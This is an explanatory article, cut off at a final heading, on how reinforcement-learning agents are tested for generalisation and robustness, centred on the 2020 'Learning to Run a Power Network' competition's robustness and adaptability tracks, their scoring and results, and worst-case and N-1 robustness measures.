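# Robustness and Adaptability as Separate Tests for Reinforcement-Learning Agents

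## What does it mean to test an agent on scenarios it has not seen?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, such as how to steer a robot, heat a building or run a power grid. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are simulated environments with an agreed way of scoring. Some benchmarks score two abilities separately. One is robustness, the ability to keep performing when something goes wrong, such as a sudden power line failure. The other is the ability to cope with conditions that differ from those in training, such as a different share of wind power on the grid. The 2020 competition "Learning to Run a Power Network" had a track for each. Its organisers called the second the adaptability track, although it did not require any learning during the test. How much a score on new scenarios means depends on how those scenarios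 relate to the ones used in training.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compares training methods on six tasks, one of which uses a simulated pendulum. The agent is a controller that has to hold the pendulum upright by applying a force to it. At each time step, the agent receives the state of the pendulum and picks a force according to a rule called its policy. The simulator then returns a reward, a number that is higher when the pendulum is closer to vertical, the pendulum moves more slowly and the force is weaker. An episode lasts 200 steps, after which the simulator resets. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The paper reports a simpler score, the share of episodes in which the pendulum stayed within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 steps.

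### From one environment to many

For a long time, researchers usually trained an agent in one environment and reported its score in that same environment. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argued in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that such a score can mean very little. A designer with a simulator can generate unlimited data and try any number of settings, and so knows the environment thoroughly before the official evaluation. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to reach a hilltop, where a program that starts with the best policy and learns nothing outscores every program that learns. They called this problem environment overfitting and proposed drawing many environments from a distribution and scoring the agent across them. In a helicopter task, for example, the wind differs from trial to trial and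 the agent does not know it in advance.

They were less worried about the kind of overfitting familiar from the rest of machine learning, in which a model memorises its training data, because a simulator can always supply fresh data. That turned out to be too optimistic. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated mazes in which the best possible return was always 2.1, and then tested them on mazes held out from training. These are the results on the simplest type of maze for agents built on convolutional networks, averaged over the three best:

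| Mazes in training | Return on training mazes | Return on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The four sets of agents looked equally good on their training scores alone. In a harsher version of the experiment, the researchers randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward, so the training mazes contained no general rule about which objects to collect. Agents trained on ten mazes still scored 2.1 on those mazes, which they could only do by memorising.

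Many researchers had hoped that a little randomness during evaluation would expose overfitting. One common technique is "sticky actions", in which the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, agents that failed on new mazes still scored well on the old ones. So an agent can withstand one kind of disturbance and still fail in a new maze. They recommended separate training and test sets even for noisy environments. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) similarly asks researchers to state which environments they used for training and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and to compare algorithms only on the evaluation environments.

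### Contexts

The usual mathematical model of a single environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor extended it to a family of environments in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015). A contextual Markov decision process has a set of contexts and a function that assigns to each context c its own Markov decision process M(c). For the pendulum, c could be its length. The agent observes the same quantities and applies the same range of forces at every length, but the effect of a given push depends on the length. For the mazes, c is the random seed that generates the layout.

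*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this model in which the context changes only between episodes. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context. Under this definition, a power line that fails halfway through an episode is most naturally part of how one environment behaves, while a different share of wind power is a different context.

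*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a recent example from heating and ventilation, generates 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 for each of six types, and splits them into a training set and a test set. Each building is a context, with its own size, insulation and, for most types, climate.

A test needs two distributions over contexts, one for training, p_train(c), and one for testing, p_test(c). The model does not guarantee that an agent can generalise from one to the other. It is easy to invent families of contexts in which the training contexts carry no information about the test contexts, and *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls generalisation from a few contexts impossible without enough structure and prior information. Training on many contexts may not be enough either. In *Quantifying Generalization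 in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues still found a sizeable difference between training and test performance when agents had trained on 20,000 mazes. The mazes varied in size, up to 25 cells across, and the agent saw only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, so it had to remember where it had been.

### Four relations between training and test

The examples below use pendulum length to show different ways the training and test distributions can be related. The ranges come from Packer and colleagues, except in the interpolation row, which is an added illustration.

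| Relation | Lengths in training | Lengths in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Same environment | 1 | 1 |
| New draws from the same distribution | random, 0.75 to 1.25 | fresh random draws, 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Interpolation | 0.75 to 0.9 and 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5 |

Packer and colleagues use "interpolation" differently, to mean new draws from the training range. The difference matters because new draws involve no distribution shift, whereas in the interpolation row the agent is tested on lengths it never trained on, though it has trained on shorter and longer ones.

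Packer and colleagues trained agents on the six tasks with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. On average, the agents succeeded in 78% of episodes when training and testing used the same fixed environment, 71% when testing used new draws from the training range, and 48% on a combined measure of performance outside the training conditions. The drop varied widely: on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, agents trained with another standard algorithm fell only from 100% on new draws to 94% outside the training conditions. The size of the drop also depends on the ranges, which the designers set by hand so that an agent trained in a single environment would struggle in the middle range and fail in the outer one.

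When two factors vary, a test can also combine familiar values in a way the agent has never met. Kirk and colleagues describe an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is an example of what they call combinatorial interpolation.

Whether a test requires extrapolation also depends on what the agent observes. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained models to predict the results of actions in one room of a simple grid world, then tested them in other rooms without further training. Models that received the agent's position on the overall map made larger errors in the new rooms, especially at positions further outside the training range. Predictions were much more stable when the models received distances to nearby obstacles instead. The new rooms' map coordinates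 were outside the training range, but the distances were largely within it. Mesbah and Wu warn that the result with distances is optimistic, because they chose distances for being less affected by a change of location.

"Unseen" is therefore a vague description of a test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a robot that succeeds in new episodes in the same kitchen, with the same objects and camera, has not shown that it can work anywhere else.

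### Expected return and the generalisation gap

Let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in context c. Averaging over each distribution of contexts gives two numbers, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them:

J_train(π) = E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from p_train

J_test(π) = E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from p_test

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

Researchers estimate both averages from a finite number of episodes. A small gap looks like good news, but it need not be. Suppose one pendulum controller succeeds in 90% of training episodes and 75% of test episodes, a gap of 15 points, and another succeeds in 3% of both, a gap of zero. The second controller "generalises" perfectly and is useless. Something close to this appears in the results of Packer and colleagues. One method, EPOpt-A2C, which was meant to produce robust agents by training on the worst-scoring episodes, had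 success rates of 2.5%, 7.7% and 2.4% where PPO had 78%, 71% and 48%. It lost almost nothing outside its training conditions because it had almost nothing to lose. (These columns come from agents with different training, so their differences are not gaps in the strict sense.)

The gap is also misleading when the test contexts are easier or harder than the training contexts. Suppose a controller succeeds in 90% of episodes with easy pendulums and 50% with hard ones, in both training and testing. If half the training pendulums are easy, its training score is 70%. The same controller scores 82% on a test with 80% easy pendulums, a gap of −12 points, and 58% on a test with 80% hard ones, a gap of +12 points.

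One way around this is to estimate how well an agent could have done in the test contexts. Taboga and colleagues trained a specialist agent on each of 100 test houses and compared these specialists with general agents trained only on other houses. The specialists' median performance was substantially better. The general agents also kept temperatures near the target in most houses but failed badly in a few, which a median does not reveal. Agents given a description of the building, such as its floor area and year of construction, did better than those without one.

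Kirk and colleagues recommend comparing agents first on test performance, with the gap between training and test performance as a supplement, for instance to choose between agents with similar test scores. That seems right, particularly since a method can shrink the gap by doing worse in training. But averaging test returns makes sense only if returns in different contexts are on comparable scales. When they are not, Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one agent beats another in the same environment, and Taboga and colleagues divide each return by that of a conventional controller in the same building.

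### Training, validation and test scenarios

A held-out set protects against overfitting only as long as nobody uses it to make decisions about the agent. Developers therefore usually divide the scenarios into three sets. The agent learns from the training scenarios. Developers use the validation scenarios to compare versions, choose settings and decide when to stop training. They then run the finished version on the test scenarios once to get its final score. Benchmark designers often draw the validation and test scenarios from the same distribution so that validation scores give a fair forecast of the final score.

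The experiment by Whiteson and colleagues shows why two held-out sets are better than one. For each type of agent, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 environments, picked the combination with the best average score, and ran it on 100 further environments. With that many candidates, the winner's score on the first 25 is partly luck, because some combination was bound to suit those environments. The other 100 played no part in the choice, so the score on them is unbiased. *Physical AI* warns against a practice that causes the same problem, in which a developer saves many versions of one agent during training and keeps whichever does best on the test data.

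How the sets differ matters as much as keeping them separate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network controller tuned on one rush-hour traffic pattern. The controller's final test should include other rush-hour patterns, because the same pattern with a new random seed is too close to what the developers have already seen.

### Zero-shot tests and learning during the test

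Tests also differ in how much the agent may learn from its experience in the test environment. In a zero-shot test, as Kirk and colleagues define it, the agent gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand, and the score is its return within a single episode. In research on transfer learning and meta-learning, the agent typically gets several episodes in the test context to adjust, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Whiteson and colleagues allowed even more, giving their agents 70,000 time steps of learning in each test environment.

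Zero-shot does not mean that behaviour stays the same throughout the episode. A policy may take into account everything the agent has observed so far. An agent with such a memory could push the pendulum, see how far it moves, and choose later forces to suit its length, without changing a single weight in its neural network. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that solve new tasks in this way. (The "context" in that name is mainly the agent's own history of observations and actions, and not the setting c that fixes the environment.)

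In practice, it is easy to mistake a test that allows adaptation for a zero-shot test. Packer and colleagues tested RL², whose network carries a memory from one episode to the next, and scored it on the second of two episodes with the same pendulum. One version succeeded in nearly 100% of episodes with new draws from the training range and 82% of those outside the training conditions, though the method did poorly on most other tasks. This was not a zero-shot test by the single-episode definition, because the agent had already had an episode with that pendulum. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results with and without adaptation separately.

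*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) applies the term "adaptation" only to agents that use their history to improve later actions while their weights stay fixed. A network that receives its whole history but ignores it does not meet this definition, so having a memory does not prove that an agent adapts.

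## How did the power-grid competition separate robustness from adaptability, and what did it find?

"Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) is a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019 to test whether reinforcement learning could help people run power grids. The 2020 edition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, attracted more than 300 participants. It had two tracks, robustness and adaptability, which the organisers considered separate problems. Their retrospective, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), calls them "equally important but orthogonal".

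### Running a grid for a week

In both tracks, the agent controls a simulated high-voltage grid of substations connected by power lines. Generators feed in electricity at some substations, and consumers draw it out at others. Each scenario covers one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At each step, the agent observes the whole grid, including the flow on every line and the output of every generator, and acts or does nothing. A simulator then calculates the new flows.

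Every line has a thermal limit, above which it overheats. Under the rules on the robustness track's page, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the simulator disconnects a line after two steps of overload, or immediately if the flow exceeds twice the limit. The electricity then takes other routes, which may also overload. Suppose three similar lines supply a city, each with a limit of 100 units and a flow of 80. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 each. Unless the agent relieves them within two steps, or ten minutes, the simulator disconnects them too and the city loses power. Engineers call this chain of failures a cascade. The scenario ends as soon as any consumers lose power or the grid splits into separate pieces.

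The agent has two main ways to relieve a line:

- **Switching** changes how the grid connects. The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, or rearrange the connections inside a substation so that it works as two separate nodes and the electricity takes different paths. This costs almost nothing.
- **Redispatching** means ordering some power plants to produce more and others to produce less. The grid operator has to pay the producers for this.

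Marot and colleagues count more than 70,000 possible switching actions, plus 40 continuous quantities for redispatching. The hard part is finding a useful action among so many. The agent can change only one substation and one line per step, and cannot change them again for 15 minutes.

Agents may also simulate an action before taking it. Grid2Op, the competition's open-source software, has a function that predicts the flows one step ahead from a forecast of production and consumption, but it cannot predict a sudden line failure. Simulation also takes computing time, and an agent had only 30 minutes to complete all 24 week-long test scenarios. An agent that survived every scenario to the end had an average of about 37 milliseconds per step, so it could check only a limited number of candidate actions.

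### How the score works

Participants could train their agents on any reward they liked, but the organisers ranked them by what it would cost to run the grid. CodaLab gives the cost of a scenario as a sum over its steps. While the grid is running, each step costs

p(t) × E_loss(t) + 2 × p(t) × E_redispatch(t)

where p(t) is the market price of electricity, E_loss(t) is the energy that the lines lose as heat, and E_redispatch(t) is the amount of production that the agent has moved. The factor of 2 is there because the operator pays both the plants that produce more and the plants that produce less. After a blackout, every remaining step of the week costs

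β × p(t) × Load(t)

where Load(t) is the total demand and β is a number greater than 1. Total demand is far larger than either the losses or the redispatched energy, so the length of a blackout dominates the cost.

The organisers then converted costs to a scale from −100 to 100. A blackout at the first step scores −100, and an agent that never acts scores 0. Completing the week at a reference cost scores 80, and completing it with losses 20% lower scores 100. Scores between these points follow straight lines. Here is an example with invented costs, in millions:

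| What happens in the scenario | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout at the first step | 1,000 | −100 |
| Blackout sooner than if the agent had done nothing | 850 | −50 |
| The agent does nothing, and a blackout follows | 700 | 0 |
| Blackout later in the week | 360 | 40 |
| Full week, with some expensive redispatching | 24 | 79.5 |
| Full week at the reference cost | 20 | 80 |
| Full week, with losses 10% lower | 18 | 90 |
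| Full week, with losses 20% lower | 16 | 100 |

In this example, an extra 4 million of redispatching lowers the agent's score by half a point, while cutting losses by 2 million would raise it by 10. According to Marot and colleagues, no participant won any of the last 20 points, so 80 was the effective maximum and the competition was almost entirely about avoiding blackouts.

The final score is the average over 24 scenarios, two for each month of the year. This average can hide differences that would matter to a grid operator. An agent that completes half of the weeks and scores 20 in the others ends up with 50, and so does an agent that scores 50 in every week and never completes one.

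The scale has two other quirks. If doing nothing is enough to complete the week, an agent that completes it scores 0 unless it reduces the losses, so a zero does not always mean a blackout. If doing nothing leads to an early blackout, small differences in timing change the score a lot. For example, when the passive agent lasts ten steps, an agent that lasts eight scores −20. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes lost up to 20 points over a few time steps, and suggest softening this part of the scale.

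### The robustness track

Grid operators plan for contingencies, which are sudden losses of a component such as a power line. In the robustness track, a program called the opponent caused them. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes its rules. Once in every 24 hours, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one line, which the agent cannot reconnect for four hours. It can attack only ten lines. To keep the competition from becoming too hard, the designers chose lines that the simulator also takes out of service for planned maintenance, so agents would already have had practice in running the grid without them.

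The opponent picks one of the ten lines at random, favoring lines that are busier than usual. The probability of attacking line i is proportional to ρ_i/α_i, where ρ_i is the line's current load as a fraction of its limit and α_i is the average of that fraction over time. Suppose there were only two lines. Line A is at 90% of its limit and averages 60%, so its ratio is 1.5. Line B is at 80% and averages 80%, so its ratio is 1. The opponent would then attack A with a probability of 60% and B with a probability of 40%. Without the division by α_i, it would keep attacking the lines that are always busy. Omnes and colleagues wanted attacks that were dangerous but also hard to predict and spread fairly evenly over the ten lines.

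The organisers gave this opponent to the participants, who could train against it as much as they wanted. According to the competition page, the test was "against that opponent on hidden new scenarios". The test weeks therefore had production, consumption and attack times that the agent had not seen, but the attacks followed the same rule and hit the same ten lines. The smaller of the two training sets contains just over 16,000 simulated days, enough for about 16,000 attacks, while the whole test had room for 168.

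The track measured average performance under one familiar kind of disturbance, the loss of a single known line for four hours a day. It did not include outages on other lines, two outages at once or an opponent that had learned an agent's weaknesses. The test was still demanding, since an agent from an earlier competition that had no opponent did far worse when the organisers added one.

The opponent was the same in training and testing, but the mix of weeks was different. The organisers picked the test weeks to cover a range of difficulties and typical problems, such as heavy demand or high renewable production, rather than drawing them at random. An agent's average score over the training weeks was therefore a poor guide to its test score.

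### The adaptability track

The adaptability track had no opponent. The organisers gave participants training data for five disclosed energy mixes, in which renewable sources supplied between 10% and 30% of the electricity. They then tested the agents on other, undisclosed mixes. Each source's share also varied by area of the grid, so a new mix could change where electricity entered the grid as well as how much of it depended on the weather.

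In Grid2Op's code for this track, every mix uses the same physical grid of substations and lines, and each new training episode uses the next mix in a fixed order. The mix is therefore a context in the sense of the previous section.

The test used four mixes, with renewable shares of 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. The first three were within the range of shares used in training, so they required interpolation, while the last required a little extrapolation. Marot and colleagues place all four mixes within the training range when they describe the track in the retrospective, but when they discuss the results, they acknowledge that the 32% mix was slightly outside it and describe it as an additional test of extrapolation.

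Participants submitted a finished agent, which then ran through the 24 weeks. The agent could have done well by using the first days of a week to work out which mix it was facing, or simply by reacting to the current flows. The score does not show which it did, so it measures zero-shot generalisation to new mixes and is not evidence that the agent adapted.

The tracks also differed in a way that had nothing to do with robustness or adaptability. The robustness track used only about a third of the grid. The sizes here come from Grid2Op's *Available environments*:

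| | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|
| Substations | 36 | 118 |
| Power lines | 59 | 186 |
| Generators | 22 | 62 |
| Points of consumption | 37 | 99 |
| Planned maintenance | yes | yes |
| Opponent | yes | no |
| Several energy mixes in training | no | yes, five |
| New in the test | the weeks | the weeks and the mixes |

Each track left out the other's main difficulty. This makes it fairly clear what each was meant to test, but it also means that their scores are not directly comparable. An agent might do worse on the adaptability track because of the new mixes, because the grid was three times as large, or because the organisers happened to pick harder weeks. Marot and colleagues say that the common scale let them compare results on both tracks, but it does not remove these differences. To separate the effects, they would have needed to run one grid with and without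 the opponent, using both familiar and new mixes in each case.

### Who won, and with what

Each leaderboard in the retrospective lists eleven entries. Seven teams appear on both:

| Team | Robustness score | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|
| rl_agent (Baidu) | 59.26 | 51.06 |
| OROAS_Power (Huawei and two universities) | 46.89 | 49.32 |
| lujixiang | 44.62 | 49.26 |
| djmax008 | 43.16 | 42.70 |
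| UN_aiGridOp | 34.72 | 16.76 |
| yzm | 33.50 | 19.76 |
| taka | 26.73 | 27.94 |

The leaderboards show different account names in second place, binbinchen for robustness and kunjietang for adaptability. However, the organisers' website, L2RPN's *Competitions*, states that the same three teams won on both tracks, and names the second as OROAS_Power, from Huawei and Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities. The retrospective also reports that the top four teams were the same on both tracks, in the same order.

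But the same team could enter different agents on the two tracks. OROAS_Power's entry on the robustness track was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its entry on the adaptability track was an expert system, a program of hand-written rules that worked through an ordered list of 200 promising switching actions and simulated their effects. Lujixiang came third on both tracks with two separate submissions, according to L2RPN Baselines' *External Contributions*, the organisers' list of past agents. Some of this was unavoidable, since an ordinary neural network built for 59 lines cannot take in readings from 186. According to Marot and colleagues, some teams spent about two months on one track and then needed only two or three weeks to produce a good agent for the other. The leaderboards therefore show that good teams could build agents for either problem, but not that any single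 agent could handle both.

Baidu's team, rl_agent, won the robustness track by more than 12 points, while the top three teams on the adaptability track finished within two points of each other. The three winning teams on the robustness track had all reached about 45 points by the middle of the competition and then stopped improving. Ten days before the end, Baidu's team gained about 10 points by changing how it trained its agent, a network with a few million parameters that chose among 1,000 actions. The team used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries out varied versions of the network and builds on the ones that do best, rather than relying only on gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. No team on the adaptability track found a comparable late improvement.

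The expert system came second on the adaptability track, scoring 49.32 against 51.06 for the best agent that used reinforcement learning. This is probably the most surprising result of the competition. A similar program from the team tlEEmCES came fifth on the robustness track with 41.38, almost 18 points behind the winner. Marot and colleagues conclude that these programs set bounds on how much machine learning had added.

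One plausible reason for the strong result on new mixes is that such a program has little to unlearn. It calculates the flows from the present state of the grid, and the same physics applies whether 10% or 30% of the electricity is renewable. A learned policy, on the other hand, may have picked up habits that suit only the mixes it trained on. The competition did not test this explanation, and OROAS_Power's own progress on the robustness track suggests that learning could add something. Their expert agent there scored between 40 and 45. A network that they trained to imitate it scored about 40, and further reinforcement learning raised this to nearly 50. (These appear to be scores from development, since the final result was 46.89.)

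The two kinds of agent were not clearly distinct. All of the top ten entries on both tracks used the simulation function, including every agent that had learned a policy. A typical entry did nothing while all lines were well below their limits. When a line approached its limit, the learned policy proposed some actions, and the agent simulated them and carried out the best. Further rules reconnected lines after an outage and returned the grid to its original layout when it was safe. The leaderboard scores measure this whole combination, so it is hard to tell how much the learned policy contributed.

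The two tracks also seemed to call for somewhat different actions. Nine of the top ten robustness entries combined switching with redispatching, compared with only five of the top ten adaptability entries. Marot and colleagues think redispatching was most likely necessary in the toughest scenarios, despite its cost. The larger grid may also have encouraged participants to use simpler approaches.

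Results further down the rankings suggest that the adaptability track was harder for most participants. About 15 of them scored above 25 on the robustness track, roughly the level of the organisers' baseline expert system. Only about half as many beat the baseline on the adaptability track. The organisers attribute this to the adaptability track's larger grid, since a smaller grid gives the agent less to observe and may take less computing power to train on. If they are right, some of the apparent difficulty of adapting to a new energy mix was the difficulty of training on a large grid.

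### The weeks that nobody completed

On the robustness track, there were nine weeks out of 24 that no agent completed, all between October and April. Marot and colleagues point out that consumption is higher in winter, so the lines are already heavily loaded when the opponent attacks. These failures suggest that the effect of losing a line depended greatly on the state of the grid at the time.

The winner, rl_agent, averaged 59.26 points over 24 weeks, for a total of about 1,422. The 15 weeks it completed contributed at most 1,200 of these, since no agent earned more than 80 for a week. At least 222 points must therefore have come from the nine weeks that ended in a blackout, as credit for lasting longer than an agent that did nothing.

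The organisers then judged whether anyone could have completed each of the nine weeks. Four looked hard but feasible through switching alone at the moment the agents failed. Three would have needed redispatching as well. The last two looked nearly impossible without measures that the competition did not allow, such as deliberately cutting off some consumers.

These judgements are uncertain. The organisers also used one of the two "nearly impossible" weeks, in December, to showcase the winning agent, rl_agent. At six in the morning the opponent cut a very high-voltage line that supplied much of the grid's top right corner, and only rl_agent survived. Over the next four hours it took 20 actions, some in sequences of three to five, while consumption kept rising. Marot and colleagues describe some of these sequences as superhuman, because human operators find it hard to study combinations of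 more than three actions. The agent then failed after a later attack that, in their view, a human could most probably have handled. That is hard to reconcile with calling the week nearly impossible.

On the adaptability track, no agent completed seven of the 24 weeks, and the failures followed the energy mix:

| Renewable share in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| 17% | At least one agent completed every week |
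| 22% | At least one agent completed every week |
| 27% | Some weeks defeated every agent |
| 32%, outside the training range | Some weeks defeated every agent |

This table is an imperfect measure of how far the agents could generalise. They succeeded near the middle of the training range and failed at the edge and beyond, but the organisers found that three of the seven failed weeks, two with the 27% mix and one with the 32% mix, looked infeasible from the start. Those weeks began with so many overloads that no agent could have prepared for them. Marot and colleagues recommend filtering out such "hot start" scenarios in future.

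The other weeks with the 32% mix looked difficult but possible. In all of them, the grid had trouble carrying large amounts of renewable electricity away from one substation, sometimes while lines in the south were also overloaded. More renewable energy causes this sort of problem for any operator, even one familiar with the mix, so an agent trained on the 32% mix might have failed in the same weeks. Without such an agent for comparison, it is impossible to tell from the failures how much of the trouble came from the mix being new and how much from it being harder.

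### What later competitions kept

No later edition repeated the two-track design. The opponent survived, while the test on undisclosed energy mixes did not.

The 2021 edition, "L2RPN with trust", again used the smaller grid with an opponent. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 edition as a single competition with one ranking on the 118-substation grid. It had an opponent, seven batteries and an energy mix with less than 3% fossil fuel, and scores again ranged from −100 to 100. Renewable energy had become a much bigger part of the task, but participants received 32 years of training data with this mix and could generate more to the same specifications. The mix made the grid harder to run, but it no longer appeared for the first time in the test.

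The 2023 environment put more emphasis on robustness. Its data follow a possible French energy mix for 2035. According to Grid2Op, the opponent can attack three of 22 lines at once, one in each of three areas. To compensate, the agent can act in all three areas at each step and look 12 steps ahead instead of one.

Researchers still use this family of environments. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents a controller for a benchmark derived from the 2023 edition. The controller completed 706 of 764 weeks (92%) in the developers' local tests. In 2020, the best agent on the robustness track completed at most 15 of 24 weeks. Some of the difference is surely progress, but the 2020 organisers deliberately picked difficult weeks, and the two grids are different.

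Recent papers disagree about what the earlier editions tested. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) labels a competition held earlier in 2020, at the WCCI conference, "Robustness" and the 2022 edition "Adaptability". The WCCI competition had no opponent, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) calls it a feasibility challenge. The 2022 edition had an opponent but no separate adaptability track. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) describes the 2022 edition as a test of robustness and of uncertain production, and mentions only the opponent for NeurIPS 2020.

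The organisers' own pages may have added to the confusion. Under its announcement of the 2022 edition, the L2RPN website links to a robustness track and an adaptability track, but both links lead to the 2020 tracks. Grid2Op's documentation describes the adaptability track's data as belonging to the "robustness" track. Anyone citing a result from the series should check which grid, opponent and energy mix it involved rather than rely on the label.

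*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic successor, and two of the 2020 organisers co-wrote it. It aims to provide a common basis for comparison, because L2RPN participants had each selected their own actions and observations. The benchmark has 39 standard tasks on seven base grids, which differ in whether they include an opponent and batteries. All seven include planned maintenance. Episodes last a month instead of a week, and the score is the survival rate, the share of the month for which the grid stays in operation. This score is much easier to interpret than the L2RPN scale, although it ignores costs.

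Comparing grids with and without an opponent does not isolate the opponent's effect, because the grids also differ in other ways. Marchesini and colleagues tested several methods, including PPO with a rule that restores the grid's original layout when it is safe. This method survived 18% of the month on a 118-substation grid without an opponent and 28% on another that had both an opponent and batteries. Opponents do not make grids easier to run, so something else must account for the difference.

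The benchmark has no counterpart to the adaptability track. None of its tasks trains an agent on some energy mixes and scores it on others, and the survival rates Marchesini and colleagues report were measured at the end of training. They list generalisation and coping with conditions that change over time among the problems for future research.

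## How is robustness measured, and against which disturbances?

A robustness score depends on two choices: which disturbances the agent faces, and how the tester combines the results into one number. Suppose two agents run a grid in calm weather, in a heat wave and in a storm, with these invented scores:

| | Calm | Heat wave | Storm | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
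| Agent B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Agent A is better on average, but agent B is better in the worst case. As with the easy and hard pendulums, the average depends on the mix of conditions in the test. The worst case depends only on which conditions the designer includes. Without storms, agent A's worst case would rise to 90.

### Average, worst case and the scores between them

Let J(π, d) be the expected return of policy π under disturbance d, and let q(d) be the share of test scenarios with that disturbance. The two scores are:

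Average(π) = Σ q(d) × J(π, d), summed over all disturbances d

Worst(π) = the minimum of J(π, d) over all disturbances d

Some scores fall between the average and the worst case. One is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% of scenarios.

The standard theory of worst-case performance is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has fixed probabilities for each next state, called transition probabilities, which a designer often has to estimate from limited data. The robust version replaces them with an uncertainty set U, which contains every set of transition probabilities that the designer considers plausible. For example, U could contain all probabilities within five percentage points of the observed frequencies. The goal, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it, is to solve

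max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) )

where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under transition probabilities P, with later rewards counting for less. The inner part finds the worst P for each policy, and the outer part finds the policy whose worst result is best. (Grand-Clément writes "sup" and "inf" instead of "max" and "min", which also covers cases where no single best or worst exists.) Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks P.

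One of Grand-Clément's examples shows that the most robust policy, meaning the one with the best worst-case return, may have to adapt to experience. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and then the agent returns to the start. Which action is rewarded is fixed from the beginning but hidden from the agent. An agent that ignores the past can do no better in the worst case than choose at random every time. A better policy is to choose at random once and then stick with whichever action the result shows to be rewarded. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, choosing at random every time guarantees an expected return of 2.37, and the better policy guarantees 4.29. An agent that knew the answer from the start would get 4.74.

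### The N-1 reward

Power grid operators have long followed the N-1 rule, under which a grid with N components should be able to lose any one and keep running normally. Omnes and colleagues turned this rule into a score for agents. At each step of a test, they simulate losing each of the ten lines that the competition's opponent could attack, one at a time. The stability score S of a line is 1 if its loss causes no overload anywhere, and 0 if it does.

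They considered three ways of combining the ten stability scores. Uniform scoring treats all lines equally, and worst-case scoring takes only the lowest. Their own method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the j-th lowest the weight

w_j = exp(−λ × (j − 1) / (n − 1))

where n is the number of lines and λ controls how quickly the weights fall. They chose λ so that the worst 20% of lines carry 95% of the total weight.

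With ten lines, the worst 20% is two lines. Each weight is a fixed fraction r of the one before, so the first two make up (1 − r²) / (1 − r¹⁰) of the total. Setting this to 0.95 gives r ≈ 0.224, or λ ≈ 13.5. The weights are then 1, 0.224, 0.05, 0.011 and so on, and add up to 1.288.

Now suppose that losing one particular line would cause an overload, while the grid could cope with losing any of the other nine. The dangerous line has a stability score of 0 and takes the weight of 1. The other nine lines contribute the remaining 0.288. Dividing by 1.288, so that a perfect score is 1, gives 0.224. The same calculation works for other numbers of dangerous lines:

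| Lines whose loss causes an overload | Uniform | Weighted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

A grid with one dangerous line out of ten breaks the N-1 rule, yet its uniform score is still 0.90. Worst-case scoring gives this grid a zero, but it gives the same zero when all ten lines are dangerous. The weighted score is a compromise, although it hardly distinguishes between three dangerous lines and ten. None of the three scores measures how severe an overload is, so a line at 101% of its limit counts the same as one at 190%.

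### The same agents with and without an opponent

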